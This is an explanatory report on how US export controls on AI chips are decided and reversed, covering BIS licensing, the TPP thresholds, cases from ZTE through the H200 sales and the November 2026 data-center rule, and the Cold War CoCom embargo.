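# Designing AI chip export controls that outlast a change of administration

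## How a chip export license is decided, and how easily the rules can change

Export controls require government permission to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge out of the country or to certain foreign buyers. The United States has kept such controls in peacetime since the 1940s. Many of the products they cover are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, the controls have covered the fastest chips for training and running AI systems. American firms such as Nvidia and AMD design these chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. The strictest chip rules apply to countries of concern, above all China.

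The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the export licensing system. It acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which gives the president wide power over dual-use exports, with few limits. Since 2025 BIS has stopped sales of one Nvidia chip to China, allowed them again within months, and opened a path for sales of a much faster one. These changes give both people who want strict controls and people who want to sell chips reason to ask whether any policy can outlast the officials who made it. A control's durability depends on how many separate bodies must agree to loosen or tighten it, and how long that takes.

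### Why a chip needs a license

BIS keeps a catalogue of controlled dual-use items, the Commerce Control List. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, and the official reason for the control is "regional stability". Whether a chip falls under the entry depends mainly on a measure of computing power that BIS devised, total processing performance (TPP). In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) the bureau replaced an earlier measure after exporters complained that they could not tell what counted as an "operation". BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the formula:

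TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed at multiply-accumulate computations (D = A × B + C), in trillions per second. Neural networks largely perform this calculation. The 2 is there because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip handles. A chip that works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers gets the same TPP either way.

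A second figure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. It catches smaller chips that a buyer could combine. A data-center chip falls in the upper tier of the entry if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The lower tier covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Chips in either tier need a license for China.

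Nvidia's published speeds give these results for two of its chips:

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, trillions of operations per second (2 × MacTOPS) | 148 | about 990 |
| Bit length | 16 | 16 |
| TPP | 2,368 | about 15,800 |
| Chip area, square millimeters | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 2.9 | about 19 |
| Position on the list | below both tiers | upper tier, at more than three times the 4,800 threshold |

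Nvidia deliberately cut the H20 down from a faster chip for the Chinese market to fall below the lower tier. It misses that tier by 32 points of TPP on one test and by a few tenths of density on the other, so the published list does not require a license for it. When officials decided in the spring of 2025 to stop H20 sales, they left the formula unchanged and told Nvidia directly that it now needed a license.

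### One application, step by step

Suppose an American exporter wants to sell H200s to a cloud company in China. The exporter files the application through BIS's online system and states the chips' TPP. As of August 2026, the filing instructions in the Export Administration Regulations still mentioned TPP allocations for particular countries, apparently left over from a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration abandoned in 2025.

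BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the regulations that governs licensing, sets the timetable. BIS has nine days to check the paperwork and refer the case to other departments. Defense, State and Energy may each review any application. Defense and State deal with regional stability, the basis for the chip controls, while Energy deals mainly with nuclear items. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A recommendation to deny must cite a statutory and regulatory basis. If a department misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection.

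Reviewers judge an application according to the review policy that applies to it. They may start from a presumption of denial, which means they refuse the application unless there is a strong reason to grant it, or they may review it case by case, on its merits. Applications for the H200 faced a presumption of denial until January 2026, when BIS moved them to case-by-case review for exporters that meet a list of conditions.

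If the departments disagree, the case goes first to the Operating Committee, made up of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. Its chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, hears the others and decides within 14 days, normally without a vote. A department that objects has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, a panel of assistant secretaries that decides by majority vote within 11 days. The next appeal, also due within five days, goes to the Export Administration Review Board, made up of the cabinet secretaries and chaired by the Secretary of Commerce, which has 11 days to vote. A department that loses there has five days to appeal to the president. With the initial 9 and 30 days, these steps total exactly 90 days, the limit by which BIS must either settle an application or send it to the president. In practice a case can take much longer, because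 the limit excludes time when the exporter is answering questions or officials are checking the buyer.

The appeals work as checks when departments disagree with one another. But a Senate-confirmed official must sign an appeal to the assistant secretaries, and the department's head must sign any appeal beyond them. The president can dismiss all of these officials. A Secretary of Defense therefore seems unlikely to appeal a sale that the president has already endorsed in public.

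The ladder also has a weak legal basis, and a president could replace the whole procedure with a new executive order. President Clinton (1995) created it by executive order in *Administration of Export Controls*, and stated in the same order that it gave nobody a right to go to court. When Congress passed ECRA 23 years later, it required "appropriate" agencies to take part in licensing but did not write the ladder into law. U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* contains only a non-binding "sense of Congress" that licensing should be consistent with Clinton's order.

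Congress takes no part in the decision at any stage. BIS must notify congressional committees 30 days before it licenses certain sales to countries the State Department has designated as sponsors of terrorism, but China is not one of them, and Congress has no advance review like the one it has over major arms sales. Before refusing an application, BIS must tell the exporter why and allow 20 days for a reply. The exporter can later appeal within the Commerce Department. An approved license generally lasts four years and caps the quantity and value of the chips.

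### Rules without notice, and few who can sue

Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain their choices, and people harmed by the final rule can challenge it in court under the Administrative Procedure Act. ECRA (50 U.S.C. § 4821) exempts what BIS does under the act from both the notice-and-comment requirement and the ordinary provisions for judicial review, with exceptions mainly for penalty cases. BIS can therefore publish a rule and enforce it the same day, as it did with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the H200 rule.

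The president's one remaining duty to Congress is to notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee before amending the regulations, and to explain why. The section requiring this sets no minimum notice period and gives the committees no power to stop the change.

BIS often asks for comments anyway, after a rule is in force, and sometimes acts on them, as it did when it rewrote the TPP formula. When a commenter questioned whether parts of the October 2022 chip rules were lawful, BIS replied in one sentence that it had determined the changes to be consistent with ECRA. Such a determination is usually final. Courts will still hear constitutional claims and claims that officials plainly exceeded their powers, but claims of the second kind rarely succeed. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected two of them: one from FedEx, which objected to liability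 for packages whose contents it did not know, and one from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile maker that wanted to come off BIS's list of restricted firms.

A practical argument for ECRA's exemption is that announcing a control in advance also alerts buyers. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) observes that signs of coming controls may let Chinese firms stockpile chips and chipmaking tools before the rules take effect. A comment period of two or three months would give them more time to do so. The exemption applies equally when BIS tightens and loosens controls, but this argument supports speed mainly for tightening, since no one needs to hoard a chip that is about to become easier to buy.

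The lack of review also weakens the few firm commands in ECRA. One bars the government from charging a fee in connection with an export license application. In August 2025 BIS approved H20 sales on terms that gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds, and in January 2026 the president imposed a 25 percent tariff that reaches H200s passing through the United States on their way to China. CRS's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) judged it debatable whether the tariff is compatible with the fee ban, and found no court decision interpreting the ban. The exporter would have the clearest standing to complain, but little reason to do so after obtaining the sale it wanted.

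### Five instruments, from easiest to hardest to undo

A decision about chips can rest on any of several legal instruments, and its durability depends heavily on which one officials choose.

| Instrument | Who must agree to change it | How long a change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on one license | BIS alone to tighten; to loosen, BIS on a new application, with the reviewing departments | A day to tighten; weeks or months to loosen |
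| Letter to one company | BIS, in practice with White House backing on a major case | A day to send or withdraw |
| Review policy | BIS, usually after consulting other departments; no formal step if officials only apply the same words differently | Days to weeks |
| Published rule | BIS, with White House review of significant rules and advance notice to two committees | In force on publication; drafting can take months |
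| Statute | Both chambers of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber over a veto | Months to many years |

A license offers little certainty, because under the licensing regulations BIS may revise, suspend or revoke it without notice, and may order back a shipment already in transit. The conditions attached to a license can also disappear. If BIS later drops the license requirement for a chip, the conditions on earlier sales of that chip generally lapse, though liability for past violations remains.

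BIS uses letters when it wants to act on one or a few firms without rewriting the list. According to CRS, BIS told the makers of chip-design software in 2025 that they needed licenses to sell to China, then withdrew the requirement in July after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. BIS also imposed the H20 requirement by letter. BIS does not have to publish these letters, so outsiders often learn of one only because the company tells its investors.

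Review policies and published rules overlap more than the table shows, because BIS writes its chip review policies into its regulations. It had to publish a rule to replace a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, which took 38 days from the president's announcement on December 8, 2025, according to dates given by the legal publisher JD Supra. Under case-by-case review, however, officials can approve every application or none without changing the rule. A firm presumption is therefore somewhat more durable than a case-by-case standard.

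The executive branch controls every instrument short of a statute. These instruments differ in paperwork and in how many officials have to sign, but a determined president can change any of them without anyone else's consent. The main difference in durability is therefore between a published rule and an act of Congress.

An act of Congress can make it harder to loosen a control, harder to tighten one, or both. A law that barred chip sales to China unless Congress approved them would slow loosening but leave BIS free to add restrictions overnight. A law that allowed new controls only when allies adopted them too would slow only tightening. Fixing the 4,800 threshold in statute would prevent BIS from raising or lowering it, which is a serious drawback when chip speeds rise every year.

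A mistaken restriction is easier to undo than a mistaken approval. If BIS lifts a restriction, the exporter can resume selling, though its customers may have found another supplier by then. Revoking a license does not remove chips already running in a Chinese data center, so six months of loose policy can have effects that last as long as the hardware.

### The law that kept expiring

Unlike its predecessors, ECRA has no expiry date. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls*, describes it as the first permanent authority over exports that does not depend on an emergency. Earlier acts ran for fixed terms so that Congress would have to reconsider the controls periodically. The last of these, the Export Administration Act of 1979, governed dual-use exports for the final decade of the Cold War. It lapsed for stretches in the 1980s and again from 1990 to 1993 because Congress did not renew it in time.

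The controls stayed in force each time the act lapsed because the president declared a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law for dealing with foreign threats, and ordered the existing regulations to continue. The Export Administration Regulations' *Legal Authority* (2001) lists the order that ended one such emergency in 1993 and the order that began the next in 1994. In the White House's *House Document 104-142* (1995), Clinton told Congress that the act's expiry on August 20, 1994 had made the new emergency necessary. The appeals ladder still used to decide chip licenses began as a stopgap, created by an order that relied on that same emergency.

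A confidential White House memo from the mid-1990s, released by the Clinton Library (2026), called an end to this reliance on emergency power "a key legislative objective". The administration and the House leadership both wanted a new act, but Congress did not pass one. It revived the old act for about nine months from late 2000. After that, the controls rested on a new emergency declaration, which presidents renewed every year until ECRA passed in August 2018 as part of the annual defense authorization act. The existing regulations remained in force because a transition clause in the U.S. Code's *Authority and Administration of Controls* preserves them until someone changes them.

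When the statute expired, the controls continued under an emergency declared by the president instead of terms set by Congress. The expiry did not push Congress to rewrite them. Every president in those years chose to continue the controls, so it is unclear what would have happened under a president who wanted to end them. But any of these presidents could have let the controls lapse by not declaring an emergency, without a vote in Congress or a new rule.

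If Congress now wrote limits on chip sales with an expiry date and then failed to renew them, the controls would not automatically end. ECRA would still be in force, and BIS could decide whether to keep the limits or drop them. There is a case for an expiry date when the law contains a speed threshold that will be outdated in five years, but it would limit how long Congress could bind the executive, not how long the controls could last.

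## Chip controls made and unmade, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018 the US government has repeatedly restricted technology sales to China and then lifted or softened the restrictions, sometimes within weeks. This pattern predates the October 2022 rules, which were the first to control AI chips as a class. An earlier example is the case of ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecom equipment.

### ZTE, 2018

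ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to shipping American technology to Iran and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. BIS kept a seven-year export ban in reserve in case the company broke the terms. On April 15, 2018, BIS activated the ban after finding that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved. The ban was a denial order, which forbids anyone to supply a named company with goods under US export controls, and it took effect at once. ZTE depended on American chips, and it halted its main operations within four weeks.

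On May 13 President Trump wrote on Twitter that he and Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business. The Commerce Department announced a settlement on June 7. ZTE would pay a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept compliance monitors chosen by BIS. BIS lifted the ban on July 13, 89 days after imposing it.

On June 18 the Senate voted 85 to 10 for a version of the annual defense authorization act that would have restored the ban. The House version had no such clause, and in July negotiators for the two chambers dropped it, keeping only limits on federal purchases from ZTE and Huawei. Trump signed the act on August 13. The act also contained ECRA, so Congress had removed an instruction to BIS from the same law that gave the bureau its powers.

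### Huawei and the first chip rules, 2019 to 2023

In May 2019 BIS put Huawei, China's largest telecom company, on its Entity List, a register of foreign firms that need a license to receive US goods. The listing took effect within a day, but BIS then softened it with temporary general licenses until August 2020. In 2020 BIS also widened a rule so that, according to CRS, US controls applied to any firm that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. Such controls are extraterritorial, meaning they bind foreign companies because their goods contain or depend on US technology.

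Controls on AI chips followed in late August 2022, when BIS sent Nvidia and AMD letters requiring licenses for their fastest data-center chips. It announced a general rule on October 7, and the rule's chip controls took effect on October 21. They applied to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with one another at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia lowered that rate to 400 on two of its chips and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to CRS.

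On October 17, 2023, BIS announced a second rule, which dropped the test of how fast chips exchange data and relied on total processing performance and performance density. The rule was due to take effect 31 days later, on November 17. On October 23, officials told Nvidia, the company with the most to sell, that the license requirement applied to its chips immediately, which cut its notice period to six days. In November, Nvidia announced three new chips for China that fell below the new limits, including the H20.

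Both rules tightened controls, and both came from the Biden administration. Much of their substance is still in force, including the effective ban on selling China the most advanced chips.

### The diffusion rule, 2025 to 2026

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced a far more ambitious scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into tiers. The United States and 18 partner countries would be exempt from licensing, while China, Russia and North Korea would face a presumption of denial. Most other countries could buy through approved data centers, with a limit on the total computing power each company could place in each country. The rule was meant to stop China from obtaining chips, or renting time on them, through third countries.

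BIS announced the rule on January 13, 2025 and gave companies until May 15, 122 days later, to comply with most of it. The long lead time was reasonable for a rule of this complexity, but it left the next administration to decide whether to enforce the rule. On May 13, after protests from chipmakers and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, before any company had to comply with its main provisions.

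After a press release stopped the published rule, its text stayed in the regulations for another 555 days, until BIS formally rescinded most of it on November 19, 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies did not know which parts were still valid in the meantime, because some of them restated older BIS guidance.

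### The H20 and the 15 percent share

The new administration's first big decision on chips was to tighten controls. On April 9, 2025, officials told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, effective immediately. The public learned of the requirement six days later, when Nvidia disclosed the letter to investors. On July 14, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses. The effective ban had lasted 96 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked its end to a trade understanding under which China would resume supplies of rare-earth magnets.

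In August, BIS approved sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 on condition that the government receive 15 percent of the proceeds, but it published no rule setting out this condition. Former officials objected that the deal traded a security decision for money and, according to CRS, argued that the United States had previously refused to negotiate export controls with China on such terms.

According to Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, though he thinks it more likely wanted to protect domestic chipmakers and press for something better. In September China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had violated the terms the regulator set when it approved an acquisition in 2020. CRS reports that those terms require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its chips. Nvidia therefore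 faced Chinese legal pressure to supply chips while American law limited what it could supply.

### The rule on affiliates

The Entity List applies to the companies it names. Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a state-backed consortium in 2020, and Honor could resume buying American technology because BIS never listed it. On September 29, 2025, BIS tried to close this gap with a rule, effective the same day, that extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on the Entity List and certain other lists.

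China responded in October with sweeping new controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on October 30, and on November 10 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the affiliates rule for a year, six weeks after it took effect. Four days before the suspension ran out, BIS filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which prolongs it to January 10, 2027. BIS said it had not considered the public comments on the original rule. On the day the extension took effect, China's commerce ministry said it would suspend its export controls on 16 American entities for two more months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The ministry attributed the step to the latest round of trade talks.

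The suspension is unusual because the restriction returns if officials do nothing before January 10, which makes tightening the default. So far BIS has needed only a short notice to keep the restriction from returning.

### The H200 decision

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance, in return for 25 percent of an unspecified sum. The same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and others. The government carried this out through a presidential proclamation on January 14, 2026, which imposed a 25 percent tariff, and a BIS rule on January 15, which moved the H200 to case-by-case review.

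The rule covers chips up to a set speed and memory bandwidth, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell line. An independent US laboratory must test the chips to confirm that they are within the limits. Exporters must certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers have procedures to keep the military from using the chips. Shipments of each chip to China may not exceed 50 percent of its US sales. Khawam reports an estimate that this cap would allow shipments equivalent to nearly 900,000 H200s, roughly twice what Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. The cap rises with US sales, so it limits China's share of sales more than the total number of chips China can buy.

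The testing requirement also allows the government to charge the tariff. Chips shipped straight from the factories in Taiwan to China would never pass through US customs, but these chips must come to the United States for testing first.

CRS found legal grounds to question this arrangement under two statutes and the Constitution. The proclamation relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. Yet it exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups and many other domestic uses. If the duty falls only on chips passing through to China, it looks more like a charge for permission to export than a way to reduce imports. The administration's defenders can reply that some domestic imports might still owe the tariff, and that a manufacturer could avoid it by making the chips in the United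 States.

The dispute over ECRA's fee ban depends on the phrase "in connection with", which is broad enough that it may cover fees the government collects under another law. If it does, imposing the tariff under Section 232 would not avoid the ban. Opponents of the tariff can point out that it and the licensing rule appeared a day apart and carried out one announcement. Supporters can respond that the chips subject to the tariff may differ from those that need a license.

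The Constitution's ban on export taxes is the hardest problem, because Congress could amend either statute but cannot authorize an export tax. The Supreme Court has read the ban to cover charges on things closely tied to exporting, such as shipping documents and insurance for export cargo. The Court allows general taxes that happen to fall on exporters, and fees that match the cost of a government service. The 25 percent tariff is based on the chips' value, so it does not resemble a service fee. The outcome would depend largely on whether a court treated the duty as a charge on imports, which is its legal form, or considered why the chips had entered the country.

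No court had ruled on any of this when CRS wrote in March 2026. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware that January to obtain its records, but they did not ask the court to strike down the arrangement. A ruling against the tariff would not by itself end the sales, because the BIS rule does not mention the payment. Officials would then have to decide whether to keep approving the exports without the payment.

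### The argument over selling chips

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made the main argument for the policy. As Khawam summarizes it, the United States is better off if Chinese AI runs on American chips, because Washington keeps its leverage. Strict controls, he argues, give the Chinese market to Huawei and Cambricon, which gain customers and revenue to spend on better chips. Selling American chips to China slows that process and brings income to American companies and the Treasury. Lutnick defended the safeguards, telling Congress in February that Nvidia "must live with" the detailed license terms.

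Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations replied that no chip export policy toward China could be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security". The January rule was meant to be all of these, and he took its weaknesses as evidence that the goals conflict. He argued that the rule would neither stop China's AI industry from catching up nor keep the chips from China's military, and that the only sensible policy was to sell China no AI chips.

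Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security focused on the certifications, which they found face "significant verification challenges". A buyer can move chips once they are inside China, and the most likely buyers have documented ties to the Chinese military. CRS had already reported that BIS has trouble inspecting licensed buyers there. Egan and Sanders criticized the rule's particular safeguards and, unlike McGuire, left open whether better ones could work.

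The two sides disagree mainly about what limits Chinese chipmaking. If Huawei lacks customers, each Nvidia sale takes revenue from it, which supports Sacks's argument. If Huawei and its suppliers cannot meet demand, they will sell every chip they make anyway, and imported chips add to China's computing power. The evidence from early 2026 favors the second view. Chinese companies wanted millions of chips, and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called China's inability to produce advanced chips at scale the "central bottleneck" holding back its AI. Sacks's case is stronger over a longer period, since a guaranteed home market could pay for the factories that Chinese chipmakers now lack.

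The claim about dependence has a separate weakness, which is that the Chinese government's policy of building its own chip industry does not seem to depend on American controls. China adopted a plan to build a world-leading chip industry in 2014, four years before the ZTE ban, and it has not relaxed that aim when American chips were available. Wei Shaojun, a vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, told state media in January 2026 that the purpose of importing chips "is to catch up better". The controls may, however, have made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips.

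### What reached China

Beijing hesitated again after the December announcement. It held emergency meetings and told large technology companies to pause their orders, then gave some of them conditional approval while reportedly requiring them to buy domestic chips as well. McGuire thought this was almost certainly a bargaining tactic.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The scale of the approvals became public on November 19, 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released license records through the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD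 chips to China. BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, between December 2025 and May 2026.

Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported that Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000. Both companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the department added some of the approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licenses. These approvals support Egan and Sanders's warning about who the buyers would be, but they do not show that any military unit has used the chips.

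Approvals are also a poor guide to deliveries. The records are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes Kessler telling the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". In the second quarter, H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

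In August Beijing let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent under its own import licenses, though most of each company's allowance was to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper line, which includes the H200, in its third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed price of about $27,000 each, that would be around 90,000 chips, a tenth of the number BIS had approved. But on November 17 Nvidia told investors that it was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast.

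The low volume weakens the predictions of both camps. China did not become more dependent on American chips, and the Treasury collected little. China also gained far less computing power than critics feared the cap would allow. For most of 2026 the Chinese government did more than the American rule to limit H200 sales, and Congress cannot count on Beijing to keep doing so.

### The turn in November 2026

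Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the second week of November after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman. She was a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was a "developing consensus" in Congress for limiting chip exports (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026), and lawmakers pressed for votes on at least four bills.

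BIS acted first, releasing a rule on November 16 that took effect three days later. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another country of concern. The threshold is a combined total processing performance of 12 million, equal to about 760 H200s. The rule also requires licenses for most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass the chips on. The administration, which had dropped the diffusion rule in 2025, thus returned to requiring licenses for exports to third countries, though in a narrower form.

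The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just accused Commerce of acting too late on Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Control over chip policy moved from one department to another within days, without any change to ECRA.

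As of the start of December 2026, much of this is still unsettled. Comments on the new rule are due by January 19, 2027, and data centers that already serve Chinese companies at this scale have until mid-February to obtain a license.

### Reversals within one administration

| Measure | Instrument | Announcement to effect | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE ban, April 2018 | Denial order | Same day | Same administration lifted it after 89 days |
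| Huawei listing, May 2019 | Published rule | One day | Still in force |
| Chip rules, October 2022 | Published rule, after letters to companies | 14 days | Same administration tightened them |
| Chip rules, October 2023 | Published rule | 31 days; six for Nvidia | Next administration kept most of them and loosened review for the H200 |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Published rule | 122 days planned | Next administration abandoned it two days before the deadline |
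| H20 requirement, April 2025 | Letter | Same day | Same administration agreed to licenses after 96 days |
| Affiliates rule, September 2025 | Published rule | Same day | Same administration suspended it after six weeks |
| H200 sales, January 2026 | Published rule and tariff | 38 days | Nvidia stopped shipping by November |
| Data-center rule, November 2026 | Published rule | Three days | In force; comment period open |

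A change of president explains the end of the diffusion rule and part of the H200 decision. In four other cases, the administration that imposed a control also gave it up: ZTE, the H20, the affiliates rule and the 2025 chip-design software requirement, which BIS withdrew within weeks. A law written only to stop the next president from undoing this one's policy would not have prevented any of those four reversals.

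These four reversals also came during bargaining with Beijing. The bargaining produced results, which is the best argument for leaving such decisions to the president. China resumed licensing magnets that American manufacturers needed, and it suspended controls of its own when BIS suspended the affiliates rule. A control fixed in statute could not have served as a concession. The drawback is that Beijing learned it could ask for concessions. After the H20 reversal, it refused the chip and pressed for better ones, and five months later Trump offered it the H200.

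## CoCom: how the Western allies ran a joint embargo from 1949

In each reversal since 2018, one government could change a control on its own. During the Cold War, the United States also belonged to a joint embargo that, on paper, it could not loosen without its allies' consent. The allies ran it through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they created in November 1949 and dissolved in 1994. Every member had a veto, but the committee's decisions were not legally binding.

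### An agreement without a treaty

By 1949 Britain and France were worried about Soviet progress toward an atomic bomb and led the talks with their neighbors on a common list of goods to withhold. Washington preferred this, and Casey, of the Congressional Research Service, cites an American telegram from February 1949 that called British leadership "most desirable". CoCom began work on January 1, 1950 with the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. It had 15 members by 1953, including West Germany and Japan, and 17 at its largest.

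The fullest public account of how CoCom worked is *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress. The agency doubted that the founders had ever written their agreement down. CoCom had no treaty and no power to punish anyone. Ministers were supposed to set broad policy but soon stopped meeting, which left the work to mid-level diplomats and technical specialists in permanent session in Paris.

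CoCom's delegates agreed on the controls, but each government wrote them into its own law, licensed its own exporters and prosecuted its own smugglers. Governments could also control more than CoCom required, and the United States always did. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, it was the only member to control re-exports. A French firm, for example, needed the Commerce Department's permission to resell an American machine abroad.

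CoCom kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods. Members rarely argued over weapons or reactors. The industrial list covered dual-use items such as computers and jet engines, and it had three grades. Members agreed not to sell goods in the top grade to communist countries without permission. They could sell goods in the middle grade up to a set quantity. For goods in the lowest grade, they only had to report the sale and monitor how the buyer used the goods.

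Members revised the lists every few years. For the 1979 review, governments had to propose additions and deletions at least four months ahead, and others could answer with counterproposals. Delegates then went through the items in two rounds and circulated a draft, which took effect after 60 days if every member accepted it. In Washington, teams from several departments assessed whether a rival could copy each item or buy it elsewhere. These teams tended to disband between reviews, so American positions often came late.

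### How one sale went through Paris

If a French company in the 1970s wanted to sell Poland a computer on the embargo list, the French government first decided whether to support the sale. If it did, it asked the other CoCom members for an exception, which permitted one sale of a listed item.

Delegates met weekly to consider such requests, and each government reviewed them at home. In Washington the State Department chaired a working group with Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, and disputes went to more senior officials. Reviewers looked at the machine's specifications, the buyer, the intended use and whether Poland could get something similar outside CoCom.

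CoCom's rules called for members to answer an export request within 18 days. Without an answer, the case rolled over for two weeks, and after that the requesting government could extend it a week at a time. A late answer kept the sale on hold, so a slow government had a temporary veto, whereas a US department that misses its deadline on a chip license today loses its chance to object. Congress's auditors examined 76 requests from 1977 and found that the United States reserved its opinion more often and for longer than other members. Some American officials did not know the deadlines existed.

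Decisions had to be unanimous, so one objection was enough for a refusal. The same rule applied to the lists. One member could keep an item on them even if the other 14 wanted to remove it, which made the embargo hard to loosen, but one member could also block an addition. In 1962 the United States wanted its allies to stop selling wide steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe, and it took the proposal to NATO because it knew Britain would refuse in CoCom. West Germany made its companies cancel their contracts, while Britain ignored the NATO decision. The Soviet Union expanded its own pipe industry and finished the line about a year late.

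CoCom's refusals also had no legal force. As one French official said, "When the real interests of a country are concerned, CoCom doesn't matter." A government could declare a "national interest exception" and let the sale proceed, though a State Department official told the Office of Technology Assessment that members had done so only about 12 times in 30 years. More often, a government kept a difficult case away from CoCom. Britain, for example, did not submit its first proposal to sell Harrier jets to China.

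The veto therefore worked only as long as members preferred losing a sale to quarreling with their allies.

### Why members stayed

Fear of the Soviet Union brought the members together, but each also needed to know that the others were not quietly selling goods it had stopped selling. The political scientist Michael Mastanduno argued in *Economic Containment* (1992), his history of CoCom, that the committee met this need. In a passage that Casey quotes, he wrote that it gave each government "immediate and up-to-date information" about what the others would embargo. Each government could then judge whether its own sacrifice was worthwhile.

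American aid gave Washington the most influence over its allies in CoCom's early years. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe. In the Battle Act of 1951, Congress threatened to cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc, but no president ever carried out the threat. The law let the president continue aid where ending it would harm American security, and in the early years CoCom exceptions gave him grounds for continuing it. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than American aid, and the threat was much weaker.

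Military protection gave Washington longer-lasting influence, particularly over Japan and West Germany. Japan had lost the war, relied on American forces and had no peace treaty with Moscow. Its governments followed the American lead on basic foreign policy until well into the 1960s.

CoCom's secrecy let member governments deny taking part, both to domestic critics and to Moscow. The United States did not reveal that CoCom existed until 1953, after members of Congress complained that NATO allies were not doing enough, and CoCom never published its lists. In 1979 West German officials still believed that CoCom would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it. Secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to judge whether the embargo worked, since they had to reconstruct CoCom's lists by comparing the members' national ones.

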